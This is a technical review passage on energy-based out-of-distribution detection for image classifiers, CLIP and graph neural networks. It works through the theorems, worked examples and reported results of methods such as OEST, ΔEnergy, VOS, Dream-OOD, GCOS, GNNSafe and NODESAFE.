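Wu and colleagues also offer a theorem on why raising the energy of transformed images should help with real outliers. Let x be a familiar image, x⁺ a transformed image and x′ an outlier, each represented by the features that enter the last layer. Let B be an upper limit on the length of these features and of the class weight vectors. The theorem assumes that, with probability 1 − α, some transformed image satisfies

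E(x⁺) − E(x) > B · ‖x′ − x⁺‖ + γ

It concludes that E(x′) − E(x) > γ with the same probability.

The only other fact the proof needs is that energy changes by at most B per unit of distance between features. If B = 2, γ = 1 and the outlier's features are a distance of 3 from the transformed image's, the assumption means that the transformed image's energy is more than 7 above the familiar image's. The outlier's energy can be at most 6 below the transformed image's, so it is still more than 1 above the familiar image's.

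The assumption therefore already contains nearly all of the conclusion. It also involves the outlier x′, which nobody has during training. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold for a trained classifier, and use the theorem mainly to motivate their loss.

Widening the gap in training doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds. A network can roughly double its energy gaps by doubling the class weight vectors, but that can double B too. SCONE's guarantee has the same weakness. The required gap also grows with the outlier's distance from the transformed image in feature space, so the assumption is hardest to meet for distant outliers.

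### Comparing the two losses

The next table gives FPR95 for a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. The hinge column reports results for the first version of OEST, and the difference column reports results for OEST*.

| Familiar set | Outliers | Energy without fine-tuning | Hinge loss | Difference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average of six sets | 48.24 | 15.61 | 15.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of six sets | 56.26 | 49.78 | 39.25 |
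| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 53.62 | 36.18 | 8.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 62.35 | 55.12 | 36.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 52.03 | 52.20 | 47.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 59.21 | 63.35 | 69.94 |

On CIFAR-10 the choice of loss made almost no difference. On CIFAR-100 the difference loss was over ten points better on average, and Wu and colleagues conclude that training has to account for log Z. However, OEST* also used a learning rate ten times as high as the hinge version's and gave the energy term a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.01. It is also unclear why a moving Z, if it were the main problem, would matter so little on CIFAR-10.

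Another possible explanation is that the difference loss moves both energies with equal force, while the hinge loss can move one much harder than the other. With margins of −25 and −7, the energy of the familiar image in the example pair is 13.81 from its margin, and the other image's energy is only 0.11 from its own. The hinge loss would therefore pull the first energy down about 126 times as hard as it pushes the second up.

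Much of the improvement over plain energy probably comes from the transformations. Another method, which trains a network from scratch to recognise how far an image has been rotated, had an average FPR95 of 17.53% on CIFAR-10 and 43.86% on CIFAR-100. Its CIFAR-100 result is better than OEST's with the hinge loss.

The order of training seems to matter as well. Training OEST* from scratch gave 31.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 15.3% for fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues suggest that a network trained on transformed images from the beginning learns to recognise them by superficial differences in texture and colour.

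Fine-tuning again does poorly on near outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, both losses did worse than no fine-tuning, and the difference loss did worst. Wu and colleagues think some transformed CIFAR-100 images overlap with CIFAR-10 images, which would prevent the energy barrier their theorem assumes from forming.

They report that deeper networks solve the problem. On this test, fine-tuning with the difference loss lowered FPR95 from 82.41% to 57.54% for a ResNet-34 and from 91.35% to 33.38% for a ResNet-50. But the baselines are puzzling, because FPR95 before fine-tuning rose from 59.21% for ResNet-18 to 91.35% for ResNet-50, while AUROC improved from 79.05% to 82.27%. Something besides depth may have differed between these networks.

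### ΔEnergy: two energies of the same image

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *△Energy*, take the difference between two energies of a single image. They use CLIP, which compares an image's features with those of a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". Each cosine similarity, divided by a temperature of 0.01, serves as a logit. The simplest version of their score works as follows:

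1. Compute the image's energy from all the similarities.
2. Set the highest similarity to zero and compute the energy again.
3. Subtract the first energy from the second. A large increase suggests a familiar image.

Suppose an image has similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 to three class texts, which give logits of 30, 25 and 20. Its energy is −30.01. Removing the top match raises it to −25.01, so ΔEnergy is 5.00. An image with similarities of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.20 has a slightly lower energy, but its ΔEnergy is only 1.31.

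These scores are almost exactly −log(1 − softmax confidence), because resetting a similarity to zero leaves a term of e⁰ = 1 in the sum, which is negligible beside terms such as e²⁵. This version of ΔEnergy therefore ranks images almost exactly as softmax confidence does at the same temperature. It also loses nearly all information about the logits' overall level, because adding the same amount to every logit changes both energies almost equally.

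By default, Zhu and colleagues reset each of the two highest similarities in turn and average the two increases. The second reset adds some information beyond the softmax confidence. Suppose two images both have a confidence of 60%, but one has the other 40% on a single class and the other has it spread evenly over four classes. The first scores 0.71 and the second 0.51, so the detector treats an image split between two classes as more familiar than one split among five.

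The main test splits ImageNet's classes at random, treating 40% as familiar and the rest as outliers. A harder version replaces the familiar images with different images of the same classes, such as sketches. MCM is softmax confidence computed from CLIP's similarities.

| Score | Ordinary images, AUROC | Ordinary images, FPR95 | Changed images, AUROC | Changed images, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
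| Energy | 76.94 | 76.72 | 67.21 | 83.94 |
| MCM | 85.81 | 53.34 | 75.66 | 70.30 |
| ΔEnergy | 87.10 | 46.40 | 78.68 | 67.16 |

ΔEnergy beats plain energy by about ten AUROC points in both tests, but MCM also beats plain energy by most of that margin. In the harder test, another version of softmax confidence had an AUROC of 78.64%, almost the same as ΔEnergy's. With only the top similarity reset, ΔEnergy had an AUROC of 86.46% on ordinary images. This version should nearly match MCM at equal temperatures, so part of the gap between them probably comes from different settings.

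Zhu and colleagues prove that ΔEnergy has a lower false-positive rate than MCM, but under conditions that make the result nearly irrelevant. The proof requires the highest similarity to be at most τ · log 2, which is 0.007 at their temperature τ of 0.01. It also uses the same threshold for both scores, whereas FPR95 uses a separate threshold for each.

### Training on ΔEnergy

Zhu and colleagues also fine-tune CLIP, using 16 labelled images per class and no outliers. Both of CLIP's encoders stay fixed, and training changes only a few vectors that take the place of words like "a photo of a". For each image, they keep the 40% to 60% of feature elements that contribute most to the best match and set the rest to zero. If E₀ is the energy of the full features and E₂ that of the masked ones, the loss is

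cross-entropy + λ · exp(average of E₂ − E₀)

The second term rewards low energy for the masked features relative to the full ones. Like the logistic loss, it has a nonzero gradient everywhere, but the gradient shrinks as the energy difference falls.

The theoretical case is a bound, ΔEnergy ≥ E₀ − E₂, which would mean that training raises the minimum score. The proof needs both an upper and a lower limit on E₂ − E₀, but the stated conditions give only the upper one. Masking can raise the top similarity by removing elements that lower it. If the top similarity rises from 0.30 to 0.40 in the first example and the others stay the same, E₂ − E₀ is −10. The stated conditions can still hold, and the bound would then require ΔEnergy to be at least 10, but it is 5. With the lower limit added, the proof can guarantee a minimum score of no more than log 2, or 0.69, which corresponds to a softmax confidence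 of 50%.

On the harder ImageNet test, the training raised ΔEnergy's AUROC from 78.68% to 81.90%. Zhu and colleagues also tested on PACS and VLCS, two collections that show the same classes in several styles or from several sources. The average FPR95 on these fell from 25.5% to 21.0% with ΔEnergy as the score, and from 27.2% to 22.2% with MCM. Most of the improvement therefore came from the training rather than from the choice of score, and the training helped even with MCM, which the loss doesn't use. Accuracy on styles or sources left out of training also rose, from 96.1% to 97.2% on PACS and from 75.1% to 81.7% on VLCS.

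## Synthetic outliers, and directions in which energy does not change

OEST makes outliers by transforming training images. Other methods generate them from a network's features, the numbers that enter its last layer. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known of these methods, virtual outlier synthesis, mainly for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name its class. Later researchers asked whether energy can detect such outliers at all, since the outputs of a last layer with few classes don't change along most directions in feature space.

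### Sampling unlikely features

VOS assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions. Training works as follows:

1. Store the features of the latest 1,000 training objects of each class.
2. Compute the mean of each class and one covariance matrix that all classes share.
3. Draw 10,000 random points from each class's Gaussian and keep the least likely one as an outlier.
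4. Pass the outlier through the last layer to get its logits and energy.
5. Train the network to tell the outliers' energies from those of real objects, alongside its usual task.

A typical sample from a 128-dimensional Gaussian lies about 11.3 units from the mean in Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the spread in each direction. The chosen point, the least likely of 10,000 samples, lies only about 14 units away. Du and colleagues do this deliberately because they want outliers near the edge of each class.

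### A logistic loss without margins

A small network φ turns the energy into another number, and the loss is

log(1 + exp(φ(E))) for a familiar object, and log(1 + exp(−φ(E))) for an outlier

Suppose φ(E) = E + 9, which puts the boundary at −9. The CIFAR-10 image at −11.19 and the house number at −7.11 are already on the correct sides, but the logistic loss still pushes the first down with a force of 0.10 and the second up with a force of 0.13. The squared hinge, with margins of −23 and −5, would push with forces of 23.6 and 4.2. As in OEST*, the logistic force is never zero. On the wrong side it levels off near 1, so an outlier that starts with a very low energy is still pushed up with nearly the maximum force, unlike in WOODS.

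This loss removes the two margins, and Du and colleagues call it "hyperparameter-free", but users must still choose its weight and how to sample the outliers. Training can also reduce the loss by changing φ alone. With φ(E) = 10(E + 9), both losses in the example are almost zero, although neither energy has changed. The loss can therefore be low even when the energies are close together, as long as φ separates them.

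Du and colleagues compared three losses on the same synthetic outliers. They took the familiar objects from PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, or BDD-100k, a set of driving scenes, and the test outliers from COCO.

| Loss | PASCAL VOC, FPR95 | BDD-100k, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared hinge | 49.75 | 54.29 |
| Extra "outlier" class | 65.25 | 52.98 |
| Logistic | 47.53 | 44.27 |

On PASCAL VOC, the logistic loss's lead over the hinge is smaller than its standard deviation between runs (2.9 points). The ten-point lead on BDD-100k is more convincing.

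### How much the invented outliers help

On PASCAL VOC, the AUROC was 83.69% for plain energy, 88.70% for VOS and 90.18% for Outlier Exposure with real outliers. When Du and colleagues used simple Gaussian noise as the outliers, the AUROC was 85.98%, so nearly half of VOS's improvement over plain energy requires no model of the classes.

The case is weaker for image classifiers. With a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, VOS lowered the average FPR95 on six test sets from 33.01% to 24.87%, whereas fine-tuning with real outliers had reached 3.32%. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, ICCV 2025) reports an average FPR95 of 43.4% on Textures, SVHN and Places365 over five training runs of VOS. Plain energy averaged 42.8% on those three sets in the 2020 paper, so VOS may have added nothing there.

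The shape of the energy function may be part of the reason. Logits are linear in the features, so energy is a concave function of the features. This means the energy at the midpoint of two feature vectors is never lower than the average of their energies. VOS samples outliers symmetrically around each class mean, so every outlier has an equally likely counterpart on the opposite side, and the average energy of the pair can't exceed the energy at the mean.

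Suppose the class mean has logits of 5 and 3 and an energy of −5.13. If one outlier has logits of 5 and 5, its counterpart has 5 and 1. Their energies are −5.69 and −5.02, which average −5.36. Moving both points further from the mean can only lower that average or leave it unchanged. If the features were Gaussian, the outliers' average energy could never exceed that of the familiar objects, whatever the weights of the last layer. VOS can still work, because real features are not exactly Gaussian and φ can learn to flag unusually low energies as well as high ones, but its loss can't simply raise the energy of every outlier above that of the familiar objects.

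### Normalising flows and generated images

FFS, a method by Kumar and colleagues, replaces the Gaussians with a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns random noise into features and gives the exact density of each one. According to the supplement to *FEVER-OOD*, FFS draws 200 samples from the flow and keeps the least likely. It uses the same kind of loss on the energies as VOS.

Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, turned invented features into pictures. Their method, Dream-OOD, uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text:

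1. Train an image network so that each image's features line up with Stable Diffusion's numerical code for its class name.
2. Find training images whose features are far from their neighbours, and add random noise to those features.
3. Keep the candidates furthest from the training data, and give them to Stable Diffusion in place of a class name's code.
4. Train a classifier on the resulting images with a logistic loss on energy.

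Dream-OOD generated 1,000 images per class. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the average FPR95 was 80.19% for plain energy, 73.98% for VOS and 40.31% for Dream-OOD. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the figures were 48.68%, 49.02% and 38.76%.

Much of the improvement probably comes from simply having realistic images. When Du and colleagues instead gave Stable Diffusion the names of 900 other ImageNet classes, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 already fell to 49.89%. The method needs no auxiliary outliers, but Stable Diffusion was trained on five billion captioned images, so the method still relies indirectly on a great deal of outside data.

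### Directions that the last layer ignores

All three methods depend on energy, which depends on the features only through the logits. Isaac-Medina and colleagues showed that some differences between features therefore can't affect it. Let h be the features of a familiar image and h + δ those of an outlier. Let W be the last layer's weight matrix, with one column per class, so that the familiar image's logits are Wᵀh (any bias terms are the same for both images). If Wᵀδ = 0, then

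Wᵀ(h + δ) = Wᵀh + Wᵀδ = Wᵀh

The logits are identical, so the energies are too. The differences δ for which this holds form the null space of the layer.

Take a network with three features and two classes. Its first logit is the sum of features 1 and 3, and its second is the sum of features 2 and 3. A familiar image with features (3, 1, 2) has logits of 5 and 3. An outlier with features (5, 3, 0) has the same logits, so both have an energy of −5.13, although their features are 3.46 apart. Softmax confidence, the top logit and VOS's φ can't separate them either.

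The dimension of the null space is the number of features minus the rank of W, and the rank can't exceed the number of classes. With 512 features and 10 classes, the null space has at least 502 dimensions.

But two images can have equal energies even when the difference between their features isn't in the null space. In the example, features of (1, 3, 2) give logits of 3 and 5, and the energy is again −5.13. Any score that condenses many features into one number assigns the same value to many different inputs. A large null space means that energy discards information, but that information might not have identified real outliers.

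### The direction of the least singular value

Isaac-Medina and colleagues also consider differences at right angles to the null space. The singular values of W measure how strongly the layer responds in different directions. If σ_min is the smallest nonzero one, a step of length d at right angles to the null space changes the logits by a vector of length at least σ_min · d, and exactly σ_min · d when the step follows the direction belonging to σ_min. If σ_min is small, an outlier could lie far away in this direction and still have nearly the same logits.

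In the three-feature example, the singular values are 1 and 1.73. A step of length 1 in the weaker direction changes the logits from 5 and 3 to 5.71 and 2.29.

The paper concludes that energy changes least in this direction, but that doesn't follow. A small step changes the energy by minus the average change in the logits, weighted by the class probabilities. The step just described lowers the energy by 0.61. A different step of length 1, which lowers the first logit by 0.15 and raises the second by 1.14, lowers the energy by only 0.12. An outlier should have a higher energy, but both steps lower it, making the image look more familiar.

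Raising the smallest singular value may also make it easier for the network to adjust energy separately from classification. In a network trained with cross-entropy and weight decay, the class weight vectors sum to nearly zero. At least one singular value is therefore close to zero, and its direction corresponds to shifting all logits equally.

### Three remedies

Isaac-Medina and colleagues propose three changes:

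- **A narrower feature layer.** An added linear layer reduces the features, for example from 512 to 100, before the last layer.
- **A penalty on a small least singular value.** The loss gains a term λ/σ_min, where λ is a weight.
- **A penalty on uneven singular values.** The loss gains a term λ · σ_max/σ_min, where σ_max is the largest singular value. This ratio is the condition number.

The first penalty can be reduced by rescaling alone. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles σ_min, and halving the features then keeps every logit the same. This rescaling doesn't change the condition number.

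A more basic problem is that the narrower layer still leaves a null space of at least 502 dimensions in the original 512-dimensional feature space. Let A be the matrix of the added layer, so that the logits are WᵀAh. With ten classes, WᵀA has ten rows, so its rank is at most 10.

With 100 classes and 100 narrowed features, the last layer is square and need not have a null space. The published paper describes this as effectively eliminating the last layer's null space, which is correct for that layer alone. But the added layer maps 512 features to 100, so it discards at least 412 dimensions, the same number the original last layer ignored if its rank was 100. The supplement states that the method does not entirely avoid the problem, but still describes the null space as smaller. A nonlinear step between the two layers would change the argument, but the paper describes the added layer as linear.

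A narrower layer could still help VOS by changing its synthetic outliers. With 128 features and ten classes, only about 10 of the 128 directions affect the logits. The least likely of 10,000 Gaussian samples has a squared distance of about 196 from the mean, but only about 15 of that lies in directions that affect the logits, compared with about 10 for an ordinary sample. The outlier is therefore unusual mostly in directions that don't change the energy. With 32 features, the outlier's 15 rises to about 22. This explanation doesn't apply to Dream-OOD, whose outliers are images.

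### Do real outliers fall in these directions?

The supplement plots energy for artificial points placed along null-space directions. The energy stays constant, as it must mathematically, but this is no evidence of where real outliers lie. Because narrowing the features improved detection, the supplement suggests that many generated outliers may have large null-space components. That inference is weak, since narrowing doesn't shrink the original null space.

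ViM, an existing detector, offers some indirect evidence. It combines the logits with a measure of how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in familiar data. In Dream-OOD's ImageNet-100 comparison, both scores used the same kind of classifier:

| Test outliers | Energy, FPR95 | ViM, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 63.80 | 15.60 |
| iNaturalist | 32.50 | 75.50 |
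| Places | 50.80 | 88.30 |
| SUN (scenes) | 47.60 | 88.70 |

Textures seem to differ from familiar images in ways that are largely not reflected in the logits, whereas the logits worked better for detecting plants, animals and scenes. However, ViM's directions aren't exactly the null space. A direct test would measure how much of the feature difference between real outliers and familiar images lies in the null space, and compare that with the same measurement for differences among familiar images.

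### What the remedies achieved

The 2024 preprint by Isaac-Medina and colleagues reports single runs. With Dream-OOD on ImageNet-100, FPR95 fell from 39.98% to 35.93%, although the abstract gives 35.83%. The narrower layer alone did slightly better, at 35.60%. The published version reports averages over five runs:

| Method and familiar set | One run, FPR95 | Five runs, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| VOS, CIFAR-10 | 33.30 → 25.48 | 33.66 → 28.22 |
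| VOS, CIFAR-100 | 72.44 → 63.51 | 71.01 → 68.57 |
| Dream-OOD, CIFAR-100 | 50.96 → 42.77 | 50.96 → 42.77 |
| Dream-OOD, ImageNet-100 | 39.98 → 35.93 | 39.33 → 36.50 |

The improvements shrank in three of the four rows. In the other row, the five-run averages match the single-run figures to two decimal places, which is hard to explain if the averages include new runs. The published conclusion still contains the preprint's figure of a 10.13% reduction on ImageNet-100, although the new averages give a relative reduction of 7.2%.

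The remaining improvement on ImageNet-100 is too large for variation between runs to explain easily. The CIFAR-10 figure needs more caution, because Isaac-Medina and colleagues tried up to 45 combinations of width and penalty for VOS and highlighted the best. They found no way to choose the penalty's weight in advance.

Several settings did serious harm:

| Setting | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
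| Dream-OOD, ImageNet-100, no remedy | 39.33 | 87.76 |
| with the least-singular-value penalty alone | 65.25 | 87.85 |
| with the condition-number penalty alone | 64.79 | 87.77 |
| VOS, CIFAR-10, no remedy | 33.66 | 94.83 |
| with 10 features | 37.61 | 91.95 |
| with 10 features and the least-singular-value penalty | 66.19 | 58.10 |
| Dream-OOD, CIFAR-100, no remedy | 50.96 | 75.61 |
| with 100 features and the least-singular-value penalty | 66.15 | 31.76 |

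Training on CIFAR-100 did not converge with 100 features and the condition-number penalty. On ImageNet-100, outlier detection got worse, but classification accuracy hardly changed. Isaac-Medina and colleagues suggest that the penalties disturbed a last layer that was already trained.

The CIFAR-10 results also fit the null-space theory poorly. Without penalties, VOS had an FPR95 of 31.19% with 96 features, 30.07% with 64 and 32.57% with 32. The 10-feature network did worst, even though it was the only one whose last layer could lack a null space.

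On object detection, the best remedy lowered VOS's FPR95 on COCO from 50.29% to 47.47%, almost the same as the 47.53% in the original VOS paper. The supplement claims an advantage over methods that don't use energy, but in its tables one such method, NPOS, which also generates outliers in feature space, had an FPR95 of 10.16% on CIFAR-10, compared with 28.22% for VOS with the remedies. On ImageNet-100, NPOS did worse than VOS with the remedies, with an FPR95 of 44.00%.

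### Outliers along low-variance directions

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, object that VOS's Gaussians are too simple a description of real features. Their method, GCOS, chooses both the direction and the distance of each outlier:

1. For each class, find the directions in which its features vary most, until these account for 90% of the variance.
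2. Start at the class mean and move along one of the remaining, low-variance directions, or along an average of them.
3. Stop at a random point between two limits. These are the 95th and 99th percentiles of the Mahalanobis score (the squared distance) among held-out images of the class.
4. Train with a hinge loss on the difference between familiar and outlier energies.

If 128 features were Gaussian, the two limits would be about 155 and 168. A familiar image with such a score is slightly unusual in many directions at once, whereas a GCOS outlier deviates in a single direction and so lies 12.5 to 13 standard deviations from the mean in that direction.

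The hinge's margin is recomputed for each batch as the gap between the 95th and 50th percentiles of the familiar images' scores, so nobody has to choose an energy level. The printed loss omits energy's minus sign and would push both groups the wrong way. The code probably has the correct sign, since the paper reports good results with the usual energy score.

GCOS also moves from the class mean in one of two opposite directions, chosen at random. By the same concavity argument, two outliers on opposite sides of the mean can't both have higher energy than the mean. If a low-variance direction lies in the last layer's null space, both outliers along it have exactly the mean's energy until training changes that layer.

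Karzanov and Detyniecki focus on outliers from the same field as the training data. Their four tests use digits in swapped colours, unfamiliar dog breeds, defective industrial parts and eye scans showing other diseases. The table gives the AUROC from the main GCOS results next to the five-run averages from the appendix.

| Test | VOS | GCOS, main result | GCOS, five-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
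| Coloured digits | 94.71 | 99.50 | 92.90 |
| Dog breeds | 99.25 | 99.55 | 97.39 |
| Industrial parts | 80.37 | 95.61 | 98.71 |
| Eye scans | 70.52 | 79.23 | 76.60 |

The five-run averages are lower than the main results on three of the four tests and lower than the VOS figures on two. The improvements on industrial parts and eye scans look more reliable. VOS has no five-run averages for comparison.

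GCOS did worse on the standard near outliers for CIFAR. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 72.5% with GCOS and 49.0% with VOS's Gaussian outliers and logistic loss. With the two datasets swapped, it was 89.5% with GCOS and 80.0% with VOS. On ImageNet-100 the methods were nearly equal, averaging 27.6% for GCOS and 28.4% for VOS.

Karzanov and Detyniecki also tried replacing the energy threshold with a statistical test that compares each image's score with those of held-out familiar images. For GCOS trained on energy, this gave an AUROC of 2.40% on dog breeds. A value this close to zero means that the scores separated the breeds almost perfectly but in the wrong order, which again points to a sign error. Karzanov and Detyniecki attribute the result to the small number of held-out images, but imprecise scores would bring the AUROC closer to 50%.

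## Graph data: unbounded energies that spread between neighbours

Most of the detectors described so far score each image on its own. In a graph, such as a collection of scientific papers linked by citations, a detector can also use an item's neighbours. *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GNNSafe, which averages each item's energy with those of its neighbours. This improved detection in their tests, but one extreme energy can make the detector misclassify several items at once.

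### What neighbours reveal

Node classification means assigning a class to each item, or node, in a graph. In Cora, a standard test set, the nodes are 2,708 papers joined by 5,429 citation links, and the classes are seven topics. Each paper has 1,433 numerical features. A graph neural network mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours at every layer, so after two layers a paper's logits depend on papers up to two links away. The energy is computed from these logits with the same formula as for images.

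Linked nodes tend to come from similar distributions. A paper from an unfamiliar field, for example, probably cites other papers from that field. A paper with borderline energy is therefore more likely to be an outlier if its neighbours' energies are high.

Cora has no natural outliers, so Wu, Chen and colleagues made three kinds:

- **Altered structure:** a second graph with randomly generated links.
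- **Altered features:** a second graph with the original links, but with features made by randomly mixing those of existing papers.
- **Left-out classes:** papers on topics that the classifier never learned.

### Averaging energies along links

GNNSafe first computes every node's energy, then repeats this update:

new E_i = α · E_i + (1 − α) · (average energy of node i's neighbours)

By default α is 0.5 and there are two updates. The network needs no extra training.

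Suppose three papers from an unfamiliar field all cite one another, and the detector flags any paper with an energy above −6. The table shows one update, first with ordinary energies and then with an extreme value for paper C.

| Paper | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | One extreme, before | One extreme, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −4.50 | −3 | −7.50 |
| B | −4 | −4.75 | −4 | −7.75 |
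| C | −8 | −5.75 | −20 | −11.75 |

With ordinary energies, the detector misses C before averaging but catches all three papers after it. The extreme value makes the detector miss all three after averaging, including A and B, which it had caught before.

The update takes a mean, so one large value can outweigh several ordinary ones, although Wu, Chen and colleagues describe it as pushing a node towards the majority of its neighbours. Averaging too often also removes useful differences between nodes. When the researchers increased the number of updates from 1 to 64, AUROC rose at first and then fell. In the example, repeated updates would give all three papers the same energy, −5 in the ordinary case and −9 in the extreme one.

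### When averaging helps

On Cora, averaging raised the AUROC of plain energy from 71.73% to 87.52% for altered structure and from 86.15% to 93.44% for altered features. For left-out classes, the AUROC rose only from 91.40% to 92.80%.

The design of the tests may explain part of this pattern. The altered papers form a graph of their own, so all of an outlier's neighbours are also outliers. Left-out classes share a graph with the familiar ones, so averaging across neighbours can mix their energies. Plain energy also already detected left-out classes well, which left less room for improvement.

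Wu, Chen and colleagues found that AUROC also rose from 64.20% to 71.06% on Arxiv, a larger citation network where the outliers were papers published after 2017.

*The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026) tests a rule for predicting when averaging will help. If a node has d neighbours and h measures how closely the neighbours match the node, averaging multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by h√d, so it should help when h exceeds 1/√d. For a node with 16 neighbours, that threshold is 0.25. Nodes in real graphs have so many neighbours that the rule predicts an improvement almost everywhere. But in the tests, averaging made detection worse for classes that a detector could already separate by their features, whatever the value of h.

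### Where extreme energies come from

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, attribute extreme energy scores to two properties of energy. It has no upper or lower bound, and adding the same constant to every logit can shift it by any amount without changing the class probabilities, so cross-entropy doesn't prevent large shifts. Averaging then spreads the extreme scores to neighbouring nodes.

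Their examples of harmful extremes, outliers with very high energies and familiar nodes with very low ones, are both on the correct side of the threshold. If such a node's neighbours belong to the same group, averaging moves them in the right direction too. Averaging does harm only if the two groups are linked or an extreme energy is on the wrong side of the threshold, as with paper C.

In the altered-structure and altered-features tests, no links join the in-distribution and out-of-distribution nodes. Yang and colleagues' method, NODESAFE, still helped more in these tests than on left-out classes. So if extreme energies are the problem, those on the wrong side are the more likely cause.

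### Evening out the logits

NODESAFE adds two terms to the training loss. One evens out the norms of the logit vectors (the square root of the sum of the squared logits), and the other evens out the sums of the logits. For logits of 5, 2 and 1, the norm is 5.48 and the sum is 8. Subtracting 4 from each logit changes the norm to 3.74 and the sum to −4.

Let ‖z‖ be a node's norm and M the average norm. The norm term is

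L_bound = average of (‖z‖ − M)² / M

Two nodes with norms of 4 and 20 have an average norm of 12, so the loss is 64/12, or 5.33. Training raises the smaller norm and lowers the larger one. The sum term, L_uniform, has the same form, with logit sums in place of norms. By default, the norm term has 999 times the weight of the sum term.

The sum term as printed is flawed because its denominator, the average sum, can be negative. For example, logit sums of 1 and −5 have an average of −2 and a variance of 9, so the loss is −4.5, and minimising it would push the sums further apart. An average close to zero would make the term very large. The norm term doesn't have the sign problem because norms can't be negative.

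If every node satisfied both terms perfectly, energy would do little to separate outliers from familiar nodes. A fixed sum and a fixed norm together determine the average and spread of the logits, so energy can vary only slightly. With three classes, a sum of 0 and a norm of 2.45, the energy must lie between −2.10 and −1.72. NODESAFE therefore depends on outliers not following the pattern that training imposes on familiar nodes. When training includes outliers, NODESAFE computes the sum term separately for outliers and familiar nodes, so the two groups can keep different average sums.

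### The bound in Proposition 3.3

Yang and colleagues argue that equal norms keep energy within narrow limits. For C classes and a norm of R, their Proposition 3.3 puts the negated energy between log C − R/√C and log C + R/√C. With ten classes and a norm of 20, the negated energy could not exceed 2.30 + 6.32, or about 8.6.

A confident prediction breaks this limit. If one logit is 20 and the other nine are 0, the norm is 20 and minus the energy is almost exactly 20. The proof finds a point where all the logits are equal and assumes, without justification, that it is the maximum. Once the norm exceeds √C (3.16 for ten classes), any small move away from equal logits at the same norm increases minus the energy, so the point isn't a local maximum.

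The lower limit is correct, and a weaker upper limit also holds. No logit can exceed the norm R, so minus the energy can't exceed R + log C, which is 22.3 in this example. Equal norms therefore keep energy bounded. But energies can still range from about −20 to 4, so equal norms alone don't ensure similar energies.

### How well NODESAFE works

Yang and colleagues report large improvements over GNNSafe. Wang, Qiu and Huang later repeated the comparison with three random seeds in *What Information Matters?* (2026). The table gives FPR95 from both papers. PubMed is a citation network of 19,717 biomedical papers in three classes. Twitch contains social networks of players from different regions. The German network is the familiar one, and the Spanish, French and Russian networks are outliers.

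| Test | Yang and colleagues: GNNSafe | Yang and colleagues: NODESAFE | Re-run: GNNSafe | Re-run: NODESAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, altered structure | 73.15 | 25.63 | 73.49 | 38.06 |
| Cora, altered features | 38.92 | 23.08 | 48.56 | 15.50 |
| Cora, left-out classes | 30.83 | 29.41 | 29.55 | 34.14 |
| PubMed, altered structure | 44.64 | 23.80 | 47.81 | 49.54 |
| PubMed, altered features | 33.89 | 22.01 | 27.62 | 50.80 |
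| Twitch, average | 76.24 | 47.00 | 81.18 | 80.62 |

The re-run confirms a large improvement on Cora's altered graphs but not on PubMed or Twitch. NODESAFE's results also varied widely between seeds. On PubMed with altered features, its FPR95 had a standard deviation of 41.88 points, so some runs must have gone very well and others very badly.

Some of the PubMed baselines in the 2024 paper also look doubtful. It lists the same AUROC for altered structure (87.52%) and the same classification accuracy (75.80%) for GNNSafe on both Cora and PubMed. In the re-run, GNNSafe's AUROC on PubMed was 92.45%, close to NODESAFE's 93.17%.

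In Yang and colleagues' tests, most of the benefit came from the norm term. Averaged over Cora's three kinds of outlier, FPR95 was 47.63% for GNNSafe with neither term, 32.07% with the norm term alone and 26.04% with both. The sum term alone raised it to 77.55%. They suggest that controlling logit shift is difficult while energy is unbounded, but the sign problem could also explain this result. Unequal norms may be the larger problem in practice, since weight decay already tends to keep logit sums near zero.

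### Fine-tuning that made detection worse

In the 2024 paper, fine-tuning a PubMed classifier with the energy-bounded loss, without averaging energies between neighbours, made FPR95 much worse for two of the three kinds of outlier.

| Outliers in PubMed | FPR95, before | FPR95, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered structure | 78.90 | 92.04 | 74.33 | 73.54 |
| Altered features | 62.47 | 90.00 | 84.16 | 78.95 |
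| Left-out class | 45.14 | 25.59 | 86.81 | 91.83 |

One possible explanation is that the training outliers closely matched the test outliers. Wang, Qiu and Huang point out that the left-out test used one PubMed class for training outliers and another for test outliers, leaving only one known class. This fits the 100% classification accuracy that most methods reached on it, although the appendix of the 2024 paper describes two known classes. Both groups of outliers were real papers with real citations, so whatever separated the known class from one group could easily separate it from the other.

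With artificial outliers, the network may instead learn to detect peculiarities of the examples it trained on. In *GOLD*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) warn that training outliers aren't guaranteed to represent later ones. They plotted energies from GNNSafe++, a version of GNNSafe that applies the energy-bounded loss to the averaged energies. On Twitch and on Cora with left-out classes, the training outliers' energies had moved far from those of the familiar nodes, but the test outliers' energies were still close to them. Even real left-out classes, then, don't always represent the outliers seen at test time.

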